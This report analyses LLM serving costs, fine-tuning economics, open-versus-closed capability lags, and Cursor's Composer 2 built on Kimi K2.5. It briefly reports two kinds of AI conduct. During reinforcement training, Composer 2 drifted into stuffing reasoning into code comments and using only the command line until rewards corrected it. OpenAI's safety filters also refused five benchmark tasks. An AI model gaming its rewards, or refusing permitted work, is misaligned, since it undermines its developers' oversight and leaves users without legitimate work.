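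While decoding, the model compares the newest token with every earlier one, using lists of numbers called keys and values that it computes for each earlier token. Recomputing these for every new token would mean reprocessing the whole prompt 300 times, so the chip saves them in a key-value cache. This Llama model has 32 layers, and each layer stores 8 keys and 8 values per token, with 128 numbers in each and 2 bytes per number. That makes 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes per token, or about 0.43 gigabytes for a finished exchange of 3,300 tokens. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so after loading the weights it has room for about 166 such exchanges.

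Batching, which means answering many requests together, saves the most money. The chip reads the weights once and uses them to generate the next token of every answer in the batch. An H100 can read about 3,350 gigabytes a second from its memory. With one shopper, it reads 8.43 gigabytes per token, so it can generate at most about 400 tokens a second. With 64 shoppers, it reads the same 8 gigabytes of weights plus 27.7 gigabytes of cached keys and values to generate one token for each shopper. That limits each answer to about 94 tokens a second, which is still faster than people read, but raises the chip's total output to as much as 6,000 tokens a second.

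Together AI, a competitor of Fireworks, rents out H100s at $3.45 an hour on reservations of one to three months. At that rate, a million output tokens cost at least $2.41 when the chip serves one shopper at a time and $0.16 when it serves 64 at once. Real costs are higher because the chip also processes prompts and because a batch is rarely full. Answers finish at different times, so good serving software fills each free place with a waiting request before the whole batch ends.

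### Four more ways to cut the cost

Every request from the retailer opens with the same 2,000 tokens of instructions. With prompt caching, the host stores the keys and values for those tokens so it doesn't have to process them again. The text has to match exactly from the first token, because each token's keys and values depend on everything before it. The retailer should therefore put its fixed instructions first and the shopper's order last. Fireworks AI advertises cache hit rates of up to 99.6% on its home page, *Own your specialized intelligence*. It reaches these rates on long runs by AI agents, which process almost the same text at every step. The retailer can get only two-thirds of its input from the cache.

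Hosts can also store weights with fewer bits. Going from 8 bits to 4 would shrink the example model to 4 gigabytes. The chip would then read 47% less per token when serving one shopper, but only 11% less when serving 64, because most of what it reads in that case is the key-value cache, which has to be compressed separately. Using fewer bits also rounds the weights more coarsely, which can change the model's answers. Fireworks says it tests every model against the maker's original and keeps the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, below 0.007. A divergence of 0.007 is roughly the difference between giving two possible next words 50% each and giving them 56% and 44%. If the figure is an average over many words, some will differ by more.

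Speculative decoding uses a small, fast model to guess the next few tokens. The main model then checks all the guesses in one pass, which takes little longer than writing a single token. It keeps the guesses up to the first one it rejects and supplies the next token itself. If it accepts each guess with probability a, and the small model makes g guesses, the expected number of tokens per pass is

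1 + a + a² + … + aᵍ = (1 − aᵍ⁺¹) / (1 − a)

With a = 0.8 and g = 4, this gives about 3.4 tokens per pass of the main model. Guessing also takes time, which reduces the speed-up. If each guess takes 5% as long as a main-model pass, four guesses add 20%, and the speed-up falls to 2.8-fold. Support answers are repetitive, so a small model trained on the retailer's own traffic might guess better. If that raised a to 0.9, each pass would produce 4.1 tokens. The method helps less on a busy chip, where checking guesses uses capacity that other customers' requests need.

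The fourth saving applies only to customers who have trained LoRA adapters, because customers who have retrained every weight can't share a base model. A host can load one base model with many customers' adapters and batch their requests together. The chip reads the base weights once for the whole batch and applies each customer's adapter only to that customer's requests. A hundred 50-megabyte adapters and an 8-gigabyte base model take up 13 gigabytes, while a hundred separate copies of the model would take up 800. Sacra's *Fireworks AI* describes this sharing as important to the company's business because it makes each customized model cheaper while keeping customers on the platform.

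Fireworks says its software processes up to four times as many tokens as that of hosts that build on vLLM, a free serving program. That figure is a best case, and Fireworks doesn't say which model, chip or competitor it applies to. Its prices give little sign of such a lead, since Together AI charges the same per token for Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM 5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Equal prices don't disprove the claim, because a more efficient host could keep the saving as profit or use it to offer faster service. But in either case, customers of the shared services don't pay less for these models.

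Comparing dedicated chips is a better test. Fireworks charges $8.00 an hour for an H100, and Together AI charges $5.49 for a comparable service, so Fireworks is cheaper per token only if it gets at least 46% more tokens out of the chip. A company can check this by running its own model on both for a day. Sacra expects any lead Fireworks has to shrink as vLLM and similar free programs improve.

### What a million tokens costs the host

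The host's cost depends on the hourly price of the hardware, the number of tokens it can process per second, and the share of that capacity that paying customers use (utilization).

cost per million tokens = (1,000,000 × hourly price) / (3,600 × tokens per second × utilization)

A server that costs $24 an hour and processes 20,000 tokens a second handles 72 million tokens an hour. A million tokens then costs $0.33 if the server is always busy and $0.67 if it is busy half the time. Eight H100s from Together AI, at $3.45 an hour each, cost $27.60 an hour, which raises the cost per million tokens to $0.38 and $0.77. At Fireworks's own rate of $8.00 an hour for each dedicated chip, it rises to $0.89 and $1.78. These figures assume 20,000 tokens a second, but actual speed varies widely with the size of the model and the length of the prompts.

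Newer chips don't automatically lower the cost. Together AI rents Nvidia's B200 for $7.99 on the same terms as the $3.45 H100, so the B200 has to process more than 2.3 times as many tokens to save money. Fireworks faces these market prices too, since it rents its chips. According to Quartz, it uses more than 20 suppliers. Sacra puts Fireworks' gross margin at about 50%, so about half of what customers pay covers the direct cost of serving them.

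A small customer's biggest disadvantage is low utilization. The retailer's 20,000 requests a day average about one every four seconds, and few arrive at night. One dedicated H100 from Fireworks would cost it $70,080 a year and sit idle most of the time. Fireworks shuts down a dedicated deployment after an hour without requests, but an online shop may never go an hour without one. The shared service avoids this problem because other customers use the chips between the retailer's requests. A year of the same requests would cost about $2,600 there on GLM 5.3 Flash, a small open model.

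Fireworks AI lets customers run their trained models on its shared service or on dedicated chips, but recommends dedicated chips for models that the shared service doesn't carry, "including one you trained". A company whose model can't share a base with others may therefore not get the shared service's low price per token.

Spheron, which rents out chips and so has an interest in the answer, calculated from July prices that renting an H100 becomes cheaper than paying Fireworks by the token at 50–60 million tokens a day, for a model with about 70 billion weights. At the $3.38 an hour that Spheron charged for an H100 on November 30 and the $0.90 per million tokens that Fireworks charged in July, the threshold is about 90 million. If the company rented the H100 from Fireworks instead, it would be 213 million. The retailer uses 66 million. A model of that size also fills 70 of the chip's 80 gigabytes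 at 8 bits per weight, which leaves little room for the key-value cache. Many companies would therefore need a second chip, and twice the traffic to break even.

### What the models cost in late 2026

The table gives list prices per million tokens for open models on Fireworks and for closed models from the labs that make them. The last column shows what 1,000 of the retailer's requests would cost at those prices, if each has 2,000 cached tokens, 1,000 new tokens and a 300-token answer. It leaves out the labs' small fee for writing to the cache, which adds little to the cost when thousands of requests share the same instructions.

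| Model | Input | Cached input | Output | 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (closed) | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 | $20.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 | $20.40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 | $10.40 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (closed) | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 | $5.20 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (closed) | $1.50 | $0.075 | $7.50 | $3.90 |
| GPT-6 Luna (closed) | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | $0.27 |
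| Kimi K3 (open) | $3.00 | $0.30 | $15.00 | $8.10 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | $2.00 | $0.20 | $10.00 | $5.40 |
| GLM 5.3 (open) | $1.40 | $0.26 | $4.40 | $3.24 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open) | $0.30 | $0.006 | $1.20 | $0.67 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash (open) | $0.15 | $0.03 | $0.50 | $0.36 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning (open) | $0.05 | $0.01 | $0.20 | $0.13 |

The open models' prices come from Fireworks's November list. OpenAI publishes the prices of its own models, and Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing* lists those of Google's models. The Claude models' prices come from Anthropic and from Franzen (2026), *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*.

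Qiao's range fits a company that moves from GPT-6.2 Astra to GLM 5.3, which is 6.4 times cheaper for these requests. But if Sol is good enough for the retailer, GLM 5.3 is only 1.6 times cheaper, and if Luna is good enough, Nemotron is the only open model in the table that costs less. Prices differ far more among open models than between open and closed ones. Kimi K3 costs 62 times as much as Nemotron 3.5 Lightning on the same service. A company therefore saves most if training lets a very small model do a job that used to need a large one.

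Training can also shorten the prompt, but prompt caching has made this much less valuable. The retailer's 2,000 tokens of instructions would account for 44% of the cost of a request to Sol without caching, but they account for 4% at OpenAI's cached price.

Companies that must keep their data in one country pay a surcharge. Fireworks charges 50% more to process data only in the United States, on every model except Muse Spark Open. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google add about 10% for similar guarantees. With these surcharges, Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $3.00 for input and $15.00 for output, compared with $2.20 and $11.00 for Sol.

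Prices per token aren't fully comparable, because each maker divides text into tokens differently. According to Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5*, the same text takes about 30% more tokens on that model than on its predecessor. A customer can avoid the problem by sending the same thousand requests to each model and comparing the bills.

### Why the cost of a finished task can be different

Many models reason at length before they answer, and hosts bill that reasoning as output. A model with a low price per token can therefore be expensive if it generates many tokens. Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking firm, measures this by dividing the cost of running its Intelligence Index, a collection of tests, by the number of tasks. It published results in the week of Qiao's claim.

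Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Kimi K3 cost $0.94 per task, at the same token prices that Fireworks charges. Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model with a comparable score, cost $1.80, or 1.9 times as much. GPT-5.6 Sol, also closed, scored two points higher than Kimi K3 and cost $1.04, or 1.1 times as much. Among lower-scoring models, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the closed GPT-5.6 Luna cost less than the open GLM-5.2, at $0.21 per task compared with $0.32, though both scored 51.

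DeepSeek's models are the best support for Qiao's claim. Programmer Simon Willison estimated from an Artificial Analysis chart that the 0731 version of DeepSeek V4 Flash cost roughly $0.028 per task, with a score of 50. If that chart and the July results use the same version of the index, GPT-5.6 Luna cost 7.5 times as much and scored one point higher. Fireworks may charge a different rate for DeepSeek from the one used in the chart, but it would have to be much higher to bring the ratio below five.

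Kimi K3's results were less favorable on newer and harder tests. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) ranked the model second to Claude Fable 5 on long office tasks that end in a spreadsheet or similar document, but it cost more to run than Opus 4.8 and took nearly an hour per task. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 vs GPT-5.6 Sol* reports results from a later version of the Intelligence Index. At their low reasoning settings, Kimi K3 cost $1.15 per task and GPT-5.6 Sol cost $0.26, though the two settings may not be equally good. At full effort, Sol scored 47 and generated 65 tokens a second, while Kimi K3 scored 44 and generated 36. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs Kimi K3* lists Kimi K3 at $2.00 per task at full effort.

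Caching explains part of the reversal. An AI agent works in many small steps and rereads everything it has done so far at each one. *Claude Opus 5.5* (Vonk, 2026) cites Anthropic as saying that cache reads make up most of the cost of such work. Suppose an agent rereads 100,000 cached tokens, takes in 1,000 new ones and writes 500. On Fireworks, Kimi K3 would cost 4.05 cents for that step, including 3 cents for the cached tokens. Claude Opus 5.5 would cost 3.4 cents, even though its list prices for input and output are a third higher than Kimi K3's. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash would cost only 0.15 cents because its price for cached tokens is very low.

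Fireworks trained a version of Kimi K3, called Ember-1, that uses 40% fewer tokens. According to Fireworks AI's *Introducing Ember-1* (2026), customers had found that Kimi K3's long reasoning made automated coding expensive, and that its lower effort settings reduced quality too much. Fireworks says Ember-1 maintained quality in benchmarks, in the company's own coding work and in live trials with customers. Ember-1 has the same price per token as Kimi K3, so the savings come from using fewer tokens per task. It is a good example of how specialization can reduce costs, though the evidence is Fireworks's own.

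In a test by Together AI, a smaller model cut costs by more than its lower token prices can explain. *GLM-5.3 vs. GLM 5.3 Flash on DeepSWE* compared the two models on 900 attempts at software tasks. Flash's first-try success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower, but it cost a seventeenth as much to run. Its token prices are about a ninth of GLM-5.3's, so it probably also used about half as many tokens.

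Mixing models gives a more modest saving. Fireworks AI's *Introducing FireRouter with Opus* (2026) describes software that sends each coding request to Claude Opus 5.5, GLM 5.3 or GLM 5.3 Flash, weighing expected quality against cost, including the cost of losing the cache when it switches models. In more than a month of internal trials, it reached 98.1% of Opus's accuracy for 57% less money, making it 2.3 times cheaper. Fireworks AI's *Kimi K3 is competitive with Fable; Kimi K3 + Fable is SoTA* says Kimi K3 can cost up to 50 times less than Claude Fable 5. The average difference was 2.9 times in Artificial Analysis's July figures, which were $0.94 for Kimi K3 and $2.75 for Fable 5.

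A failed task also has a cost that isn't on the AI bill. Suppose that each time the retailer's assistant fails, a person has to take over, which costs $5. If a cheaper model resolves 69% of requests instead of 70%, staff handle ten more in every thousand, which costs $50. That is more than twice the $20.80 the retailer would pay for the same thousand requests on GPT-6.2 Astra. For work like this, a small difference in quality matters more than any difference in token prices. This can also favor owning if the company's own model resolves more requests than the general one.

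### What the customer pays besides tokens

The chips for a training run are a minor expense. Suppose the retailer has 10 million tokens of examples and the model trains on them three times. Training Qwen 3.8 27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, would cost about $123 at Fireworks's rates and $32 at Together AI's. Training the much larger Kimi K3 would cost about $980 at Fireworks.

Reinforcement fine-tuning costs more because the model has to write many answers. If Qwen 3.8 27B writes eight answers to each of 500 requests and repeats this 20 times, the retailer pays Fireworks about $1,350, mostly for training on the 80,000 answers. A team rarely gets the result it wants from one run. Fireworks needed more than 50 training experiments and over 200 evaluations to make Ember-1. Fifty runs at $1,350 would cost $67,500, and fifty runs on a model the size of Kimi K3 would cost several times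 that.

Staff cost more than chips, and they have to repeat much of their work when a better base model comes out. A company that rents a model also has to write prompts and test each new version, so only the work beyond that is an added cost of owning. Suppose the extra staff, training runs, evaluation and retraining cost $500,000 a year, which might pay for two or three experienced engineers and their computing budget.

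Suppose the company pays $2.00 per million tokens for a rented model and $0.40 for its own, a fivefold difference at the low end of Qiao's range. The company saves $1.60 per million tokens.

To cover its extra costs, the company must process 312.5 billion tokens a year ($500,000 ÷ $1.60 per million tokens). At 3,300 tokens per request, that is about 259,000 requests a day, 13 times the retailer's traffic.

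The result is similar at current prices. Moving from GPT-6.2 Sol to GLM 5.3 Flash saves $1.47 per million tokens for the retailer's mix of cached, new and output tokens. The table shows how much the saving depends on which two models are compared.

| Rented model | Owned model's base | Saving per 1,000 requests | Requests a day to recover $500,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | GLM 5.3 Flash | $20.44 | 67,000 |
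| GPT-6.2 Sol | GLM 5.3 Flash | $4.84 | 283,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | GLM 5.3 | $1.96 | 699,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Kimi K3.1 Pro | −$0.20 | never |
| GPT-6 Luna | GLM 5.3 Flash | −$0.09 | never |

These figures assume that the trained model runs on the shared service at the base model's price. At 20,000 requests a day, the retailer would pay about $152,000 a year even for Astra, so it could not recover $500,000 even if its own model ran for free. It would need much cheaper upkeep, several models sharing one team, or a gain in quality that saves staff time.

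Heavy users can exceed the break-even volume of 312 billion tokens a year. Fireworks processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day and says over 10,000 companies use it, an average of 4 billion tokens a day each, or nearly five times the break-even volume. The average is misleading, though, because a small number of large customers probably bring in most of the revenue, according to Sacra. Companies that run an open model without training it avoid most of the extra costs, so they can benefit at much lower volumes.

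### The labs' cheap models and discounts

The labs also sell small models for routine work. Anthropic recommends Claude Haiku 5.5 for high-volume jobs such as classification and routing, which is what the sorting half of the retailer's assistant does. Its prices start at $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output, and OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6 Luna. Anthropic lists the previous Haiku at $1 and $5. Even after allowing for the 30% rise in token counts, the old model costs nearly eight times as much as the new model's starting price for the same text. A customer of the old Haiku could save an amount within Qiao's range by switching to the new one, without training a model.

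Larger closed models have become cheaper as well. Anthropic cut the price of its Fable model by 20% in November, and GPT-6.2 Astra costs 20% less than GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 costs 40% less to run than Opus 5 on typical work, because its prices are lower and it uses fewer tokens. Each cut makes owning harder to justify. If the rented model's price in the break-even example fell by 20%, from $2.00 to $1.60, the company would need to use 417 billion tokens a year to break even, instead of 312 billion. Open models can become cheaper too, but Kimi K3's output price is nearly four times that of its predecessor, K2.6.

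Discounts for jobs that can wait favor neither owned nor rented models. Fireworks charges half price for these jobs, and 30% less for some models when they run on spare capacity that may become unavailable at any moment. OpenAI and Google also offer half-price processing for such jobs on many of their models.

Some of the labs' low prices are temporary. Google's half-price offer on Gemini 4 Argon ended on November 30, so its price doubled to $4.00 for input and $20.00 for output. The price of Gemini 3.8 Flash will double on January 1, 2027. Companies that own their models but rent chips also face price increases. Fireworks charged $7.00 an hour for an H100 and $10.00 for a B200 in July, according to Morph's *Fireworks AI Pricing*, and by November it charged $8.00 and $13.00. A company that owns its weights can respond by moving the same model to a cheaper host, while a company renting a closed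 model usually has to switch to a different model and test its assistant again.

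## Do specialized open models match the best closed models?

A cheaper model doesn't help the retailer if it passes more shoppers on to staff. Without further training, the best open-weight models are roughly three to six months behind the best closed ones. Training a model for a single task can close most of that gap, at least for a while. The best-documented example is Composer 2, a coding model that the software company Cursor trained with Fireworks's help and released in March 2026. On Cursor's own test, it scored about as well as the best closed models on sale that month, for a fraction of the price. It did less well on public tests, and by the summer newer closed models were more than ten points ahead of it.

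### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Between January 1 and May 28, 2026, open-weight models trailed closed ones on this scale by an average of four months, or 8 points. Epoch measured the time gap for each day by finding the most recent date on which the world's leading model was not clearly better than the best open-weight model available that day.

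The estimated lag depends heavily on what "clearly" means. The index scores are estimates, so Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. Under its lenient rule, an open model had caught up with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch required the open model's main estimate to be higher, the lag grew to six months. The 8-point gap is about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

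In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap on December 3 using a different scale, Artificial Analysis's Progress Index. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

The lag also depends on when someone measures it, because it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. The earlier Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-R1 started 95 and 130 days behind, respectively. A company that trains one of these models and uses it for a year will end up with a much longer lag than on release day.

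Epoch thinks its estimate may understate the gap. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their makers work harder at raising public scores. Closed labs also hold back some of their strongest models, though that matters little to a retailer that couldn't rent them. A benchmark that every good model nearly aces will also show no gap, so SemiAnalysis, a research firm, compared open and closed models on the benchmarks that defined the state of the art in each period.

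In some fields, open models are further behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity, measured in October 2026, and about seven months in a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The British government's AI safety institute put the cybersecurity lag at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). These tests did not cover business tasks such as handling late parcels, and the models tested had no extra training for one company's work.

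### How Cursor trained Composer 2

Cursor sells a program in which software developers hand coding tasks to AI agents. It had little freedom to set its own prices because it depended on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which also compete with it, as The Decoder's *Cursor takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Composer 2* explains. Its researchers also had a technical reason to build a model. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor and Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks argue that a model's weights can hold only so much, so a model that devotes all of them to coding in Cursor can be both better at that job and cheaper to run.

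According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the team chose Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, after testing how much candidates knew about coding and how well they predicted Cursor's own code. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion weights and uses 32 billion of them for each token.

In the first stage, Cursor continued Kimi's original training to predict the next token, using a large collection of text that was mostly code. It then did a short round of supervised fine-tuning on coding tasks. To test whether this stage helped the next one, the team gave three copies of a smaller Qwen model different amounts of extra next-token training, then put them all through identical reinforcement training. The copies that had become better at predicting code also earned higher rewards.

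The second stage was reinforcement fine-tuning on a huge scale. The model attempted each task several times inside a copy of Cursor's software, with the same tools that customers' agents use. Cursor scored the attempts for correctness, brevity and sound engineering, and trained all the model's weights rather than an adapter. During training, the model began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, and at times it stopped using any tool except the command line. The team watched for such behavior and added rewards to correct it. It also set a penalty for effort that rose quickly at first and then flattened, so the model learned to be quick on easy tasks but could still work for a long time on hard ones.

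Fireworks ran the model while it made these attempts. Cursor updated the weights on separate chips and sent the changes to Fireworks's clusters in the United States and Europe after every step. Each step alters the weights only slightly, so the compressed changes took up a few gigabytes, even though the model has more than a trillion weights. Rounding differences can send the same token to different parts of a mixture-of-experts model, so Fireworks's software recorded which parts had handled each token, and Cursor's training software reused most of those choices.

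In Fireworks AI's *Cursor Composer 2*, Cassano says Cursor chose this arrangement because it has "finite engineers" and wanted them to work on training. Fireworks saved Cursor from building a hosting system, but Cursor's own researchers prepared the data, designed the rewards and wrote the training software. A retailer without such researchers would need a lot more help from Fireworks than Cursor did.

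### How well it scored, and at what price

Cursor built its main test, CursorBench, from its engineers' real coding sessions. The requests are short and vague, and the typical solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used public tests. The tasks come from private work, so no rival could have seen the answers in training. But Cursor chose the tasks and the marking scheme, and it trained Composer 2 to work in the same software it used for the test.

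The table compares Composer 2 with its base model and three closed models. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is from Cursor's own run and the second is from the model's maker. For Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench, the first number is instead from the test's public leaderboard.

| Model | CursorBench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (open base) | 36.0 | 47.3 / 50.8 | 65.1 / 73.0 |
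| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 61.7 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | 58.2 | 58.0 / 65.4 | 75.8 / 77.8 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (closed) | 59.1 | 64.8 / 77.3 | 74.8 |
| GPT-5.4 (closed) | 63.9 | 66.5 / 75.1 | 76.8 |

On CursorBench, further training closed about nine-tenths of the gap between Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4. Results on public tests were weaker. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which asks models to fix bugs in several programming languages, Composer 2 scored only 0.7 points above the result Moonshot reports for the original Kimi K2.5. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, it scored 13.4 points below the result OpenAI reports for GPT-5.4.

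Part of the difference comes from the software around the model. GPT-5.4 scored 8.6 points lower on Terminal-Bench in Cursor's software than in OpenAI's run, partly because OpenAI's safety filters refused five tasks, which Cursor counted as failures. This fits Breunig's argument that a model works best in the software its maker trained it for. The CursorBench column is the most relevant one for a developer who uses Cursor all day. The other two columns are better for comparing general capability, and they show that Composer 2 is less capable than GPT-5.4.

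Price was the clearer advantage. Composer 2 cost $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, according to VentureBeat. Claude Opus 4.6 cost ten times as much for both. GPT-5.4 cost five times as much for input and six times as much for output. Fireworks puts the saving at "6–10x" without naming the models it compared. However, the price Cursor charged for Composer 2 may not reflect what the model cost to run. Only about a month earlier, Cursor charged seven times as much for its previous model, Composer 1.5.

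Cursor didn't mention Kimi when it launched Composer 2. Within hours, a developer who goes by Fynn found the base model's name by routing the program's traffic through his own computer, VentureBeat reported. Cursor then confirmed that the base model was Kimi. Its vice president Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the finished model had gone into the base and the rest into Cursor's own training, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026).

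If Robinson's figure is right, Composer 2 is a poor guide to what ordinary fine-tuning can do. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, which would put Cursor's own training at about 1.7 × 10²⁵. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token. The retailer's run of 30 million tokens on a model with 27 billion weights would need about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than a three-millionth of the estimate for Cursor.

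### What Cursor did next

Cursor soon followed Composer 2 with Composer 2.5, built on the same version of Kimi K2.5. Cursor used 25 times as many artificial tasks to train it, and Cursor's own training made up 85% of the total computing, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. That implies nearly twice as much training as Cursor had given Composer 2.

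Cursor published the results below for a revised version of its test, CursorBench 3.1, which adds planning, bug-finding and code review. The scores aren't comparable with those in the earlier table. Cursor calculated the cost of each task from the models' list prices.

| Model | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, highest effort (closed) | 72.9% | $18.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, highest effort (closed) | 64.8% | $11.02 |
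| GPT-5.5, highest effort (closed) | 64.3% | $4.37 |
| Claude Fable 5, low effort (closed) | 64.2% | $5.70 |
| Composer 2.5 | 63.2% | $0.55 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code (open) | 52.7% | $1.92 |
| Composer 2 | 52.2% | $0.56 |
| Kimi K2.6 (open) | 47.6% | $1.27 |
| Kimi K2.5 (open base) | 31.9% | $0.87 |

Composer 2.5 scored nearly as well as GPT-5.5 at an eighth of the cost. Cursor warns that small differences in score may be due to chance, so the two are effectively tied. Fable 5 scored well above both but cost 33 times as much as Composer 2.5.

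DeepLearning.AI's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 came third on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents, first on a set of especially hard software tasks, and second for both speed and cost per task. These results are the strongest evidence that a specialized open model can compete with the best closed ones, because a firm with no stake in Composer did the measuring.

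Cursor's next model was Grok 4.5. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, which had bought Cursor, released it on July 8, 2026, and Musk called it "an Opus-class model, but faster", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Cursor and SpaceXAI trained it jointly on trillions of tokens from developers' work with Cursor's agents. Its training was broader than Composer 2.5's because it also included science problems, research papers and other office work. The newsletter *Model Drop* (2026) concluded that the Composer line "appears to be dead", at least for now, and gave Grok 4.5's price as $2 for input and $6 for output.

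So the company with the most successful specialized model put its private data into a more general one once it had a frontier lab behind it. That may reflect its new owner's plans more than any weakness in Composer. Cursor's customers also still want rented models. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that the program took the name Grok Build on November 30. Three days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to withdraw its models from the program.

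### Results from other companies and researchers

Few companies have published as much as Cursor. Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, said that fine-tuning models with Fireworks cut its response time from about two seconds to 350 milliseconds, but that figure doesn't compare quality. Cresta, which sells software to call centers, reported running its adapters on Fireworks for about a hundredth of the cost of GPT-4. OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023 at $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. It now sells GPT-6 Luna for less than a hundredth of that, so a customer could have saved as much by waiting for a cheaper OpenAI model.

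OpenPipe, a company that sold tools for reinforcement fine-tuning, made a more useful comparison in April 2025. It trained Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion weights, to answer questions by searching a person's emails. The emails came from Enron, the collapsed energy company, and another model wrote the questions. OpenPipe reported that its model answered 96% of them correctly, while o3, then OpenAI's newest large reasoning model, answered 90% and cost about 64 times as much. The small model could beat a much larger one because the task was narrow and the answers were easy to check. Real users may ask messier questions than the ones in this test, though.

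The widest comparison is *LoRA Land* (Zhao, Wang, Abid and colleagues, 2024), which fine-tuned ten small open models on each of 31 tasks to produce 310 specialized models. On average, these scored 34 points above the same models before fine-tuning and 10 points above GPT-4. GPT-4 still scored higher on six tasks, mainly broad ones such as writing Python code and answering exam questions from many subjects. The researchers worked for Predibase, which sold fine-tuning, and they gave GPT-4 only simple prompts. Better prompts might have narrowed the gap.

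*Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg, Lipton and colleagues, 2024) compared medical models with the general open models they were built from, choosing the best prompt for each model separately. When the prompt included three worked examples, the medical language models did better in only 12.1% of comparisons, tied in 49.8% and did worse in 38.2%.

Differences in training can explain these two results. The models in *LoRA Land* were trained on the same tasks they were tested on. The medical models mostly had extra training on medical text, and were then tested on medical questions that a good general model could often answer already. This suggests that a thousand well-labeled examples of its own refund decisions would help the retailer more than a large collection of articles about retail.

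### Will the next general model overtake it?

Pan warned that a fine-tuned model falls behind as better general models come out. If a general model beats it at the task it was tuned for, the owner has paid for an advantage that lasted a few months. This is the most serious objection to Fireworks's bet, and BloombergGPT is the standard example.

In March 2023, Bloomberg, the financial data company, announced BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion weights that it had trained from scratch on 363 billion tokens of financial documents and a similar amount of general text. Few companies have had better private data for training a financial model. OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks earlier. Later that year, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) compared the two. On ConvFinQA, a test of linked arithmetic questions about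 company reports, GPT-4 scored 76% without being shown any examples, and BloombergGPT scored 43%. GPT-4 was also better at judging whether financial news was good or bad, but BloombergGPT was slightly better at picking out names of companies and people.

In a more recent example, Cursor made Composer 2 by training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which raised the model's score on CursorBench 3.1 by 20.3 points, according to Cursor's figures. In the same figures, Moonshot's own successor, Kimi K2.7 Code, scored 20.8 points more than Kimi K2.5 without Cursor's training. Anyone could soon download a model that matched Composer 2 on Cursor's benchmark, although at list prices it cost 3.4 times as much per task as Composer 2.

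Fireworks and its supporters can reply that the retailer's data outlasts any one base model. The retailer can reuse its marked conversations, test and grader whenever a better model comes out. Bloomberg didn't have this option with BloombergGPT, because it had built the base model itself and would have had to start again. The retailer could replace Kimi K3 with Kimi K3.1 Pro and repeat the training, but it would have to discard its old adapter, which fits only the matrices of the model it was trained on, and search for new training settings.

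This reply is correct but incomplete, because retraining doesn't remove the lag. The releases Raschka lists were two to six months behind the closed frontier when they came out. A company that started on release day and took the six to ten weeks Fireworks Lab promises would launch with a base model three and a half to eight months behind. If it retrained once a year, the base would be up to 20 months behind by the time it was replaced, and the company's own data would have to make up for that lag.

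How much the same data will improve a better base model is also uncertain. If the new base already does most of what the training taught the old one, retraining will bring a smaller gain for the same work. At Hebbia, for example, new open models improved results more than retraining would have. Composer 2.5 shows that more training on an old base can restore a lost lead, but Cursor didn't try its method on a newer Kimi model, so the result doesn't show how much a better base would gain.

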